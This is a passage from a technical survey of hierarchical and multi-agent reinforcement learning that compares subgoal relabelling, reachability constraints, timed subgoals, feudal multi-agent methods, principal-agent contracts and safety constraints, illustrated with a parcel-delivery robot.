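HAC also beat HIRO on the three robot tasks where Levy and colleagues compared them. But HIRO doesn't relabel goals to create successes, a serious disadvantage when rewards are rare, so the results are weak evidence about which method of correcting the manager's subgoals is better. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two methods of relabelling the manager's subgoals in a U-shaped ant maze over five runs. Both sped up learning, and HIRO's worked better.

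Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, point out a weakness in each method. HAC can't handle task rewards that the agent collects along the way, because two routes to the same place may earn different rewards, such as 1 point and 10 points. HIRO can handle them, but after it changes an entry's order from "six metres" to "three metres", the manager can no longer learn directly from that entry about the six-metre order, which it might give again.

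Liu and Jing's remedy uses the fact that the result of an action doesn't depend on the subgoal behind it. If the robot drives 0.2 metres east, it ends up in the same place whether its subgoal was to go two metres or six. A recorded step can therefore help estimate the value of any subgoal under the current worker, as long as the estimate accounts for how many steps remain before the manager sets the next one. Liu and Jing combine these one-step updates with relabelled experience like HIRO's. After ten million steps in Ant Fall, their method succeeded 32.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for their version of HIRO, averaged over five runs.

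### Paying the manager for the worker's success

Relabelling corrects the manager's records but doesn't directly reward it for setting subgoals that suit the worker. Kreidieh and colleagues add this incentive in a method called CHER, for cooperative hierarchical reinforcement learning. The manager maximises

$$J'_{\text{manager}} = J_{\text{manager}} + \lambda\, J_{\text{worker}}$$

where $J_{\text{worker}}$ is the worker's expected subgoal reward and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. During training, the algorithm calculates how a small change in the subgoal would change the worker's expected reward, and adjusts the manager's policy accordingly. The manager can therefore learn that a waypoint is too far away before the robot has made any deliveries. The worker still learns from the subgoal reward alone.

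In Ant Gather, CHER reached a return of 4.10 ± 0.18 over ten runs, compared with 3.04 ± 0.54 for the same hierarchy with $\lambda = 0$, though it learned more slowly at first. In a traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars on a single-lane highway and had to break up stop-and-go waves. CHER scored 4,546 ± 431 over ten runs, compared with 3,852 ± 200 for the standard hierarchy. Only CHER's cars improved on the average speed of human traffic.

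CHER can also be combined with relabelling. Adding its objective to HAC improved HAC's results in Ant Gather, though CHER alone still did better.

Kreidieh and colleagues also found that the worker's policy changed less between updates under CHER, which makes the manager's problem more stable. They prove that when the worker's policy changes only slightly, the results of the manager's goals can change only by a limited amount. The bound is very loose because it includes a factor raised to the power of twice the goal interval. If that factor is 1.5 and the interval is ten steps, this term is more than 3,000, while the change being bounded can never exceed 1.

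The weight $\lambda$ has to be small. In Ant Gather, moderate values slowed early learning but improved final results, while larger values slowed learning throughout or stopped it. The best values in the four tasks were between 0.005 and 0.02.

If the weight $\lambda$ is large, the manager may set subgoals that are too easy. A waypoint six metres away gave the parcel robot's worker a total subgoal reward of −15, because the worker loses points until it arrives. If the manager tells the robot to stay where it is, the worker gets 0, the highest possible total. Suppose moving to the waypoint raises the expected task reward by 0.1. The manager then gains $0.1 - 15\lambda$ by sending the robot there, which is positive only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.0067. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the manager gets more reward by leaving the robot by the lift.

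It isn't clear that trivial subgoals caused the problem in Kreidieh and colleagues' experiment. Such subgoals should have raised the worker's reward, but the largest weights didn't raise it much above its level at the best setting. The researchers suggest that the worker's training signal overwhelmed the manager's.

Results from HAC also suggest that managers can learn to set subgoals that are too easy. When Levy and colleagues penalised every missed subgoal, including those the worker missed because of its own random exploration, performance fell significantly. They think the managers began to set subgoals very close to the agent, because random exploration is less likely to make the worker miss those, and then had to learn longer sequences of subgoals.

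### Limiting the distance

A distance limit avoids rewarding the manager for setting ever easier subgoals. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, penalise only subgoals that the worker couldn't reach before the next order. If $d$ is the smallest number of steps needed to reach the subgoal and $c$ is the goal interval, their method, HRAC, subtracts

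$$\eta \max\left(\frac{d}{c} - 1,\; 0\right)$$

from the manager's objective, where $\eta$ is a weight. With an interval of ten steps, a waypoint 15 steps away costs $0.5\eta$. Waypoints two steps away and ten steps away both cost nothing, so the manager can choose between them by task reward alone.

The limit doesn't have to rule out the best policy. Instead of setting a desk 40 steps away as the subgoal, the manager can set the point the robot would reach after ten steps on the way, and a perfect worker would take the same ten actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a substitute always exists if the worker is perfect, actions have no random effects and the agent can get from any state to any other.

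Straight-line distance is as misleading here as in the worker's reward, because walls can separate places that are close together. HRAC therefore records, throughout training, which pairs of places the agent has travelled between within $c$ steps, and trains a network to classify new pairs as reachable within $c$ steps or not. *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021), which develops the method further, adds that the worker then only has to learn to reach nearby subgoals reliably.

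The record has an entry for every pair of places the agent has visited, so HRAC has to divide a continuous space into a grid, and very large spaces are a problem. The record also depends on what workers have managed so far. If none has yet crossed a doorway within ten steps, the network may treat the other side as out of range even though a better worker could get there.

Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, measure reachability by the fraction of the distance left at the end of the interval:

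$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\text{final distance to the subgoal}}{\text{initial distance to the subgoal}}$$

A worker that starts 10 metres from its subgoal and finishes 3 metres away has a ratio of 0.3. One that starts 5 metres away and finishes 2 metres away has a ratio of 0.4, which is worse even though it finishes closer. The parcel robot's current worker always has about 35% of the distance left after ten steps, so its ratio is the same for a waypoint two metres away as for one six metres away. The manager therefore can't improve the ratio by choosing the nearer waypoint, whereas in CHER that choice could improve the worker's reward. The manager can still get the best possible score by telling the worker to stay put, because Luo and colleagues set the ratio to 0 when the agent is already at its subgoal.

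BrHPO penalises both the manager and the worker for a high ratio, which is why its reachability is called bidirectional. In two ant tasks, removing the manager's penalty hurt performance more than removing the worker's. The manager's penalty again needed a moderate weight. When it was too small, the manager didn't account for what the worker could do, and when it was too large, the manager explored less. BrHPO did better overall than HIRO and CHER in mazes and robot-arm tasks over five runs. In Ant Maze, it succeeded about 90% of the time with goal intervals from 5 to 50 steps.

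### Setting a time as well as a place

As a worker improves, its manager's timing can also become wrong. Suppose the parcel robot has to enter a lift that opens at step ten, and the manager regains control as soon as the robot reaches a subgoal. At first the worker takes ten steps to reach the lift, so the manager learns to send it to the door and then straight in. With practice, the worker arrives in six steps, and the manager's next subgoal sends it into a closed door. HAC's relabelling doesn't help, because the robot reached the same place both times and only the state of the lift differed.

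*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (HiTS) solves this by having the manager specify when the worker should reach each subgoal. The worker earns a reward of 1 if it is at the subgoal at the set time and 0 otherwise, and the manager doesn't regain control until then. A timed subgoal such as "be at the lift door in ten steps" keeps its meaning as the worker gets faster. The manager also receives a small penalty for each subgoal it sets, much like the deliberation cost for switching options, so that it doesn't set a new one at every step.

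HiTS combines timed orders with HAC's relabelling, apart from the tests. The HiTS paper proves that if the agent can't influence the moving parts of its surroundings, the manager's relabelled entries then follow a fixed pattern, however the worker changes. A lift that keeps to a timetable meets this condition, but a tennis ball doesn't, because the racket has to hit it. The manager can still set the arrival time to the moment of contact, and it gradually learned to do this in a simulated tennis task.

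In a game where the agent has to set a platform moving at the right moment, HiTS succeeded about 86% of the time and HAC about 40%. Some HAC agents solved the game and then got worse as their workers sped up. Adding only the time to HAC's subgoals made it less successful, because its workers kept pursuing subgoals whose time had already passed. In the tennis task, HAC's success rate started to fall after about 1.5 million steps, while HiTS reached about 40% within 20 million.

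### Preferring predictable results

Some reachable subgoals are still risky. *S3* (stable subgoal selection) gives the example of a worker that may or may not squeeze through a narrow doorway but will almost certainly reach a nearby junction. The method trains a network to predict where the agent will be at the end of the interval. The prediction can contain several outcomes, such as "through the doorway" and "stuck in front of it". The manager receives a penalty proportional to the variance of the predicted position.

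*S3* applies the penalty as a potential, so the manager gets most of it back later. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 times the variance. If the first subgoal has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 1, the manager loses 0.04 and then gains 0.03. Over an episode, only the penalty for the last interval remains. The potential is meant to steer the manager towards reliable subgoals during learning without changing which policy is best.

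The researchers added this penalty to HRAC and compared the result with HRAC and HIRO over five runs of five million steps:

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Ant Push | 18.6% | 13.4% | 18.0% |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% | 79.0% | 83.2% |

The penalty clearly helped only in Ant Fall, where a badly placed block can make the task impossible. In Ant Push, the differences were much smaller than the variation between runs. The penalty made little difference in Ant Maze, where walking is fairly predictable. A goal interval of ten steps worked best there, and training became unstable with intervals of 50 steps or more.

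HIRO's scores vary so much between papers that comparisons across them are unreliable:

| Who tested HIRO | Training steps | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nachum and colleagues | 10 million | 92% | 66% |
| Liu and Jing | 10 million | 0% | 9.6% |
| *S3* | 5 million | 13.4% | 5.9% |

Some of the difference arises because Nachum and colleagues report the best policy found during training, and because *S3* trained for half as long. Implementation also matters, since Kreidieh and colleagues' version of HIRO did far better in Ant Gather than the original, though they couldn't say why. Both newer methods beat HIRO in Ant Fall under matched conditions, but neither came close to HIRO's original score.

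### Failures that remain

The worker can easily reach the corridor that ends at a locked door, so none of these methods would discourage the manager from choosing it. It passes HAC's tests, lies within HRAC's limit, gives the worker a good reward under CHER and has a predictable result under *S3*.

Some of the remedies could worsen the problem of a worker earning its subgoal reward without reaching the intended place. If a robot can stop on the wrong side of a wall and still count as having arrived, HAC records a successful test, and CHER rewards the manager for choosing waypoints where this happens. *S3* doesn't detect the problem, because a robot that always stops behind the same wall is predictable. HIRO's relabelling is less vulnerable because it uses the worker's actions and ignores its subgoal reward.

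The methods also assume that subgoals are meaningful to the worker. If the worker ignores them, its predicted actions are the same under all ten of HIRO's candidate subgoals, and the choice between them is arbitrary. If a learned goal space has collapsed, the worker appears to reach every subgoal, so HAC's tests never fail and CHER gives the manager the highest possible bonus for subgoals that carry no information.

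## One manager with several learning workers

The hierarchies described so far control a single agent. Even in the 1992 maze, which had many managers, only one chain of orders was active at a time. If ten robots share a building, the manager has to set subgoals for ten workers that see different things and act at the same time. It must divide the task among them as well as order the steps, and the robots can get in each other's way. Each robot's learning also disturbs the others, because a corridor that one robot has learned is quick becomes slow once three others learn to use it.

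### One reward for the whole team

The simplest way to train a team is to give every agent the same reward, such as the total number of parcels the robots deliver. The designer doesn't have to write any subgoals, and no agent can increase its own reward by lowering the team's. But each agent's contribution is hard to infer from the shared reward.

Suppose each of ten robots is rewarded with the team's average progress. A robot that moves one metre closer to its desk raises this reward by 0.1. If the progress of each of the other nine varies independently by about a metre, the reward varies by about 0.3 because of them. The robot would have to repeat the move about nine times, and average the rewards, to reduce this noise to the size of its own effect. If the reward covered only the robot's own progress, the effect would be clear after one move.

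An agent trained on a shared reward can also learn to do nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call this the *lazy agent* problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Once one agent has a useful policy, a second agent's clumsy attempts may lower the team's reward, so the second agent stops trying. In the paper's football example, the weaker scorer learns not to shoot.

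In a small version with two robots, A reliably delivers one parcel per round and B is still learning. When B tries to deliver its own parcel, it succeeds 20% of the time, but half the time it blocks A and prevents A's delivery.

| What B does | B's deliveries | A's deliveries | Team reward | B's reward for its own subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its dock | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tries, before it has practised | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
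| Tries, after practice | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

With the team reward, B learns to stay in its dock, because staying gives 1 and trying gives only 0.7, so it never gets the practice that would make 1.8 possible. With a reward for reaching its own desk, B earns more by trying. Compared with B staying in its dock, the team loses 0.3 per round while B learns and gains 0.8 per round afterwards.

Individual subgoal rewards don't fully remove the problem. The manager still learns from the team's deliveries, so it may learn to give B the subgoal of staying in its dock, and B will then do nothing. B's own reward also doesn't count the deliveries that A loses, so it gives B no incentive to stay out of A's way.

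Sunehag and colleagues' remedy for lazy agents needs no subgoals. It learns the value of the team's joint action as a sum of one value per agent, and each agent chooses its actions using its own value. Teams of language models can also have lazy agents. In a trained pair described in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), the model meant to do the reasoning often produced blank output.

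### Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies

*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) presents FMH, a method that applies the 1992 design to separate agents.

1. The designer appoints one agent as manager and writes a fixed list of messages, each of which stands for a reward function. In the experiments, a message names a landmark, and the reward is the negative distance to it.
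2. The manager sends a message to each worker.
3. Each worker observes its message and computes its own reward from what it can see.
4. Only the manager learns from the task reward. To its learning algorithm, sending a message is an action like any other.

This is reward hiding with several workers at once, though a designer can leave some costs with the workers.

Ahilan and Dayan illustrate the manager's role with a game in which two players each earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. If each player tosses a coin, they earn 0 half the time. If one player is the manager, it can send a message that rewards the other only for choosing action A, and then choose B itself.

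A manager that starts learning too early may stop assigning subgoals that its workers haven't mastered yet. Ahilan and Dayan therefore trained only the workers for the first 10,000 episodes. The untrained manager sent messages more or less at random, so the workers practised every subgoal. Both levels then learned together. This schedule also gives an unskilled robot like B practice before the manager can learn to leave it in its dock.

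Each message also stayed in force for eight steps of a 25-step episode, since a worker can't reach a landmark if its orders change at every step. Without this rule, FMH did only about as well as its strongest competitor. Keeping each message for even one extra step helped greatly. Skipping the early worker training did less harm, and FMH still beat both competitors.

In the first task, a "speaker" sees which coloured landmark each "listener" must reach but can't move. The listeners can move but don't know their targets. FMH made the speaker the manager. The competitors paid every agent the shared task reward. In one, DDPG, each agent learned only from its own observations and actions. In the other, MADDPG, each agent's value estimates could also use everyone else's during training. Ahilan and Dayan also measured a policy that ignores the messages and goes to the middle of the landmarks. After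 100,000 episodes, the average rewards per listener were:

| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG | Going to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

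With one listener and few landmarks, MADDPG did slightly better than FMH, and with three landmarks it settled on a policy in less than half as many episodes. FMH did better when there were more landmarks or more listeners. With ten listeners, both shared-reward methods did worse than a policy of going to the middle.

The second task required the workers to coordinate. Three workers had to cover three green landmarks and avoid three blue ones, but only the manager could see the colours. Workers lost a point whenever they collided. After 150,000 episodes, FMH covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and both competing methods had over four times as many collisions as FMH. In another version, one worker was lighter and faster than the others. When two targets were near and one was far, the manager sent the fast worker to the far one every time.

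The comparison favours FMH in some ways. FMH's messages already had a meaning, whereas the competitors' speakers and listeners had to invent a code. In the second task, FMH penalised only the workers involved in a collision, while the competitors shared the penalty among all agents. This difference may explain some of the drop in collisions. Ahilan and Dayan state that their result holds "given an adequate set of subgoals from which to choose". The experiments show that one manager can direct many workers with a good list of subgoals, but the designer still has to write that list.

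A later military simulation gives some support outside these small tasks. In *Leveraging Organizational Hierarchy to Simplify Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Ustun and Kumar, 2024), a commander tries to delay an enemy advance by assigning each subordinate one of 116 waypoints. Averaged over 20 runs, the hierarchy earned 89% of the maximum delaying reward, compared with 76% for the best agents trained without it. The enemy followed fixed rules and did not learn.

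### Two obedient workers and no delivery

With several workers, a plan can fail even when every subgoal is sensible and every worker achieves its purpose. Suppose the manager orders robot A to wait where the next job will arrive, either at the mouth of a narrow corridor or in front of the lift. It also orders robot B to pick up a parcel, either from a storeroom at the end of the corridor or from an office that B can reach only by the lift.

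B drives down the corridor, A parks at its mouth, and B picks up the parcel. Both have satisfied their subgoals, but B can't get out, and the parcel is due before the manager issues its next orders. The four possible pairs of orders earn these task rewards:

| A waits | B goes to the storeroom | B goes to the office |
|---|---|---|
| At the corridor mouth | 0 | 1 |
| In front of the lift | 1 | 0 |

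The workers earn full subgoal rewards in all four cases. Testing whether each subgoal is reachable wouldn't help either, because each robot can reach its own.

The manager has to judge the two robots' orders as a pair. If it scores them separately, it can't learn to avoid the problem. When it tries all the pairs equally often, for example, each order earns 0.5 on average. Adding a score for A's order to a score for B's can't reproduce the table either, because the two pairs on one diagonal would have the same total as the two on the other, while the real totals are 0 and 2. Value decomposition has the same limitation when it adds up the agents' values.

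The number of possible sets of orders grows exponentially with the number of workers. In Ahilan and Dayan's second task, three workers and six landmarks allow 216 sets, and only six of them cover all three targets. FMH's manager coped with this, but ten workers with the same landmarks would allow about 60 million sets. The ten-listener task was easier because each listener had its own target, so the manager could choose each message separately.

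Giving the workers part of the task reward could help, if A can see that it is blocking B. Suppose A earns a subgoal reward of 1 for waiting in place through the whole interval and loses 0.2 if it moves aside for a moment, while B's delivery earns a task reward of 1. If the subgoal reward has weight $\alpha$, A moves aside when

$$1 + 0.8\alpha > \alpha$$

which holds for any $\alpha$ below 5. If ten robots split the task reward equally, A's share is only 0.1, and $\alpha$ must be below 0.5. The larger the team, the less a shared reward does to correct a bad combination of orders. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026) uses a mixture of this kind to match orders with drones or ground vehicles. Its worker receives the shared reward plus a bonus for using the type of vehicle the manager prefers, or a penalty for using another.

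Training the workers separately would make the corridor problem harder to discover, because a robot trained alone would never meet another robot in a corridor. In *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each agent learns its part of the task alone. Whenever it needs a teammate to do something, the training program simulates that event after a random delay. This stops the agents from disturbing each other's learning, but it assumes that they affect each other only through those events.

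### Managers and workers in a graph

Workers can also avoid some conflicts by exchanging information. Feudal graph methods treat every manager and worker as a node in a network. Managers send orders down the hierarchy, and nodes on the same level send messages to their neighbours.

In *Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning*, Marzi, Khehra and Cini (2023) first used this design within a single simulated robot. The workers are the robot's limbs, sub-managers direct groups of limbs, and one manager directs the sub-managers. The hierarchy did best on the humanoid and the two-legged walker, which need the most coordination. On a one-legged hopper, it was no better than simpler designs. The hierarchy generally did poorly without messages between neighbouring limbs, so the managers' orders did not replace that communication.

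*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025) introduces HiMPo, which extends the design to separate agents. Unlike FMH, HiMPo needs no list of subgoals, because its goals are vectors whose meaning the designer doesn't specify. Like HAAR, it rewards workers according to the manager's advantage, but it calculates this separately for each worker, from that worker's own environment reward and the manager's estimate of that worker's future reward. HAVEN, an earlier method by Xu and colleagues, calculates the advantage from the whole team's reward, which makes it harder to tell which workers contributed.

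Marzi, Alippi and Cini tested HiMPo in a game where ten agents collect resources. An agent can consume a resource for an immediate reward or deliver it to a fixed place, which makes the game last longer and may earn more in the end. They also tried paying the workers in other ways:

| Workers' reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's advantage only | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 |
| Manager's advantage plus their own environment reward | 1,682 | 768 | 381 |
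| Their own environment reward only | 565 | 446 | 375 |

On the hard version, all the competing methods learned to consume resources for themselves. To see why a worker might do this, suppose consuming a resource earns 4 at once, while delivering it earns nothing at once but raises the manager's estimate of that worker's future reward by 6. If the worker receives only the advantage, delivering is better by 2. If it also receives its environment reward, consuming brings 8 in the current interval and delivering still brings 6. A short-sighted worker would then consume the resource, while a far-sighted one would also count later rewards and still deliver it.

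The 2023 system for limbs adds the environment's reward at every level, apparently without this harm. One likely reason is that all the limbs share the success of one body, while each agent in the resource game has its own reward. In a second test of HiMPo, with robots exploring a grid, giving workers their environment reward made little difference.

A middle level also helped in the exploration test. HiMPo gave each sub-manager an area of the map and reassigned the robots as they moved. With seven robots, it scored 121. Keeping the groups fixed lowered the score to 82, and removing the sub-managers lowered it to 96.

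The score fell furthest, to 67, when the sub-managers' reward left out what each worker had earned. A sub-manager then received the same amount for every order it gave during an interval, so its reward didn't show which orders had helped. A shared reward causes the same credit problem among workers. Marzi, Alippi and Cini also warn that badly chosen rewards can make sub-managers compete. For example, if only the first visit to a cell counts, two sub-managers might send robots to race for the same cell on their border.

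HiMPo comes with a proof like HAAR's, which also assumes that only one level learns at a time.

Some newer systems have no single manager. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), each agent sets its own short-range waypoints using information about nearby agents and obstacles. This removes the need for a manager to search through every combination of orders, but the agents must learn to choose compatible waypoints.

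### Workers with rewards of their own

A feudal manager decides what its workers are rewarded for and gives up nothing to reward them. It can't do this if the workers are robots that belong to different companies, each with its own costs and aims. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) includes such workers in its model of a manager agent, noting that a worker might put its own tasks ahead of the overall goal. The manager then has to pay such workers to cooperate. In *M³RL* (2018), an early system of this kind, a manager offers each worker a goal and a bonus, and has to learn how large a bonus each worker needs, given its preferences.

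In economics, a *principal* pays an *agent* to do work, and a *contract* states what the principal will pay for each outcome. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) combined contracts with reinforcement learning. In one of its examples, the agent can either work, which costs it 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time, or idle, which costs nothing and succeeds 10% of the time. A success is worth about 1.56 to the principal, who sees the outcome but not the action.

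If the principal pays $b$ for a success, the agent is willing to work when

$$0.9b - 0.8 \ge 0.1b$$

so the smallest sufficient payment is 1, assuming that the agent works when the two choices are equally good. The principal then expects to keep 0.5, compared with about 0.16 if it pays nothing. If it offers 0.99, the agent idles, and the principal's expected gain falls to about 0.06. A tiny mistake in a learned contract can therefore be very expensive. Ivanov and colleagues suggest adding a small extra payment for safety, which they call *nudging*. In this example, an offer of 1.05 would leave the principal with about 0.46.

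In a longer task, the agent also considers the contracts it can expect later. Ivanov and colleagues' method finds the agent's best response to the current contracts, then the principal's best contracts for an agent that responds that way, and repeats. They prove that in a task of $T$ steps this reaches a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* within $T+1$ rounds. In such an equilibrium, neither side can do better from any state by changing only its own policy, so the principal can't rely on threats it wouldn't want to carry out.

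They tested a version for several agents in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. A player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. If Blue takes a red coin that Red could have reached, Blue gains 0.2 but Red misses out on 1, so the pair earns 0.8 less in total. The principal can prevent this by paying Blue slightly more than 0.2 to leave the coin alone.

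The principal recommends an action to each player and bases the payments on what both do. The payments make following the recommendation each player's best choice, whatever the other does. A contract like this could also solve the corridor problem by paying robot A to move aside only when B needs to get out.

During training, the players earned as much in total as fully cooperative players, and the payments came to just over 30% of that total. Ivanov and colleagues then kept the principal's policy and trained new players from scratch. The total and the payments stayed about the same, and the players followed the recommendations in roughly 80% to 90% of states. Paying a constant share of the players' total earnings worked much worse on the same budget, because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others.

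These results depend on the principal knowing a lot about the players. During training, it has access to their value estimates, which a company would be unlikely to share with a customer. In the Coin Game, it also sees every action. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) drops the assumption that both sides understand the environment in the same way, so its principal must infer what the agent believes. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) deals with several agents whose actions are hidden, and reports finding no earlier practical algorithm for that case. Hidden actions make lazy agents harder to deal with, because a principal that sees only that a parcel wasn't delivered can't tell which robot stayed in its dock.

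## Placing safety constraints at the manager or the worker

A parcel robot that keeps bumping into walls and trolleys can still earn the full task reward. The designer could subtract a penalty for each collision, but would have to guess how much delivery time a collision is worth. For example, if the robot loses 0.05 per step and 1 per collision, a shortcut that saves four steps increases the expected reward whenever the collision risk is below 20%. A constraint lets the designer limit collisions directly, but in a hierarchy the designer must also decide which level has to satisfy it.

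### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost $c_t$ at each step and a limit $d$ to an ordinary decision process. The agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

If each contact with an obstacle has a cost of 1 and the limit $d$ is 10, the robot may average up to ten contacts per delivery. The best policy is the one with the highest reward among those that stay within this limit.

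A common way to train such an agent is to subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from its objective and let training adjust $\lambda$. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \text{expected cost} - d\big)$$

The designer sets the limit at ten contacts, and training adjusts $\lambda$, the penalty for each contact. If the expected number of contacts is 14, $\lambda$ rises. If it is below ten, $\lambda$ falls.

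A limit on the expected total still permits very bad episodes. A robot that makes no contacts in half its deliveries and 20 in the other half satisfies a limit of 10. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that low costs early in an episode can offset high costs later, and requires the rest of the episode to satisfy the constraint after any history the agent might reach. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2023) instead limits the average cost of the worst episodes, called the *conditional value at risk*. The worst half of the robot's deliveries averages 20 contacts, which breaks a limit of 10. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) requires safety at every step of every episode, which suits car crashes better than a limit on the average.

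An agent can also satisfy a limit by doing nothing, so a low cost means little without a success rate. In a C-shaped maze, Gorbov and colleagues assigned a simulated ant a cost of 1 for each step it spent too close to a wall, with a limit of 25 per episode. One single-level constrained method had a cost of only 6.8 but never reached the goal, mainly because the ant stayed still. Pankayaraj and Varakantham also report in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems* that existing constrained methods do badly on complex tasks with long episodes or rare rewards.

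### Letting the manager issue only safe subgoals

A manager can check the likely result of a goal before giving it to the worker. *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (Huang, 2025) does this for a simulated car.

1. Every ten steps, which is once a second, the system lists 12 possible subgoals along the car's routes.
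2. For each one, a network predicts how the car and the nearby vehicles would move during the next second if the car pursued it.
3. A fixed rule checks whether the predicted paths collide. If they do, the system subtracts $10^8$ from that subgoal's score.
4. The manager turns the scores into probabilities and picks a subgoal. Those with a predicted collision now have a probability of practically zero.

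In 150 test drives, the full system had 5 collisions and 142 successes. Without the manager's check, it had 17 collisions and 122 successes. Both versions penalised the worker for collisions during training, so the check reduced collisions beyond what the penalty achieved alone. The benefit also depended on the quality of the predictions. When the check assumed that other vehicles would keep a constant velocity, the system had 13 collisions.

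The check has no effect on the manager's choice when every subgoal leads to a predicted collision, because subtracting the same number from all 12 scores leaves their differences unchanged. A designer would need a separate fallback for this case, such as an emergency stop.

The path to a safe subgoal can also be unsafe. If the manager sends the parcel robot to a clear patch of floor behind a stack of boxes, the robot may hit the boxes on the way. Gorbov and colleagues found that when they judged only the safety of the destination, the manager could learn to put subgoals behind obstacles. They therefore added an estimate of the safety cost from when the manager issues the subgoal until the end of the episode.

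Lu and colleagues make the manager alone responsible for keeping a path's total cost within a limit. They first train a worker to travel between nearby points without regard to cost, and learn how the cost of each short trip varies. A planner, acting as the manager, then builds a tree of waypoints from the start and adds a waypoint only if the estimated cost of the path to it stays within the limit. Because the worker's training doesn't involve the limit, the designer can change the limit without retraining.

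In a maze where each step in a hazardous area had a cost of 1, nearly every run reached the goal. The share of runs that exceeded the cost limit was 4% with a limit of 4, and 6% with limits of 7 and 10. In a harder version, each hazardous step had a random cost of 0, 1 or 2, and the average cost of the worst tenth of runs was required to be no more than 10. It was 12.1, which Lu and colleagues attribute to approximations in the learned cost distributions. Even so, only 7% of all runs had a cost above 10, compared with 30.5% for a similar planner without constraints.

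A manager's check depends on its predictions of what the worker will do. If the manager is a language model, its predictions may not account for what is physically possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a manager can propose plausible subgoals that no robot could carry out, and recommends first checking each one against hard physical constraints.

### Constraining the worker

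The worker observes the state at every step, so it can react to a trolley that rolls into its path after the manager has given an order. The designer can penalise the worker's costs or train it under a constraint. *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* does the latter, and reports that its hierarchy kept performing well in scenarios where prioritising safety made a single-level policy perform worse.

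A third method is a *shield*, which replaces unsafe actions just before the agent takes them. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, describes one version that looks for the nearest safe action:

$$a^{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g^\top a + C \le d$$

Here $a^{\text{ref}}$ is the action the worker chose, $C$ is the current cost and $g$ is a learned estimate of how the action will change it. Suppose the parcel robot is 0.9 metres from a wall and must stay at least 0.3 metres away, and the worker chooses to drive one metre forward. If the cost is the robot's distance into the forbidden strip, negative while it is outside, then $C = -0.6$, $g = 1$ and $d = 0$, and the shield shortens the move to 0.6 metres.

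*GUARD* classifies this method as hierarchical, and *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also calls a policy with a safety monitor a hierarchical policy. Neither arrangement needs a manager that sets subgoals, so a safety result for a "hierarchical" agent may not involve a manager and worker at all.

A shield that looks only one step ahead can approve an action that leaves no safe action afterwards. Suppose a robot is moving two metres per step, can shorten its step by at most one metre each time, and is 2.5 metres from a wall. The shield allows another full-speed step because the robot would stay half a metre short of the wall. On the next step the robot must move at least one metre, and it crashes. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this one-step lookahead as a limitation of one hierarchical system's shield.

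Ahmad and colleagues address the problem with a *control barrier function*, $b(s)$, which is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The worker's action must satisfy

$$\dot b + \alpha(b) \ge 0$$

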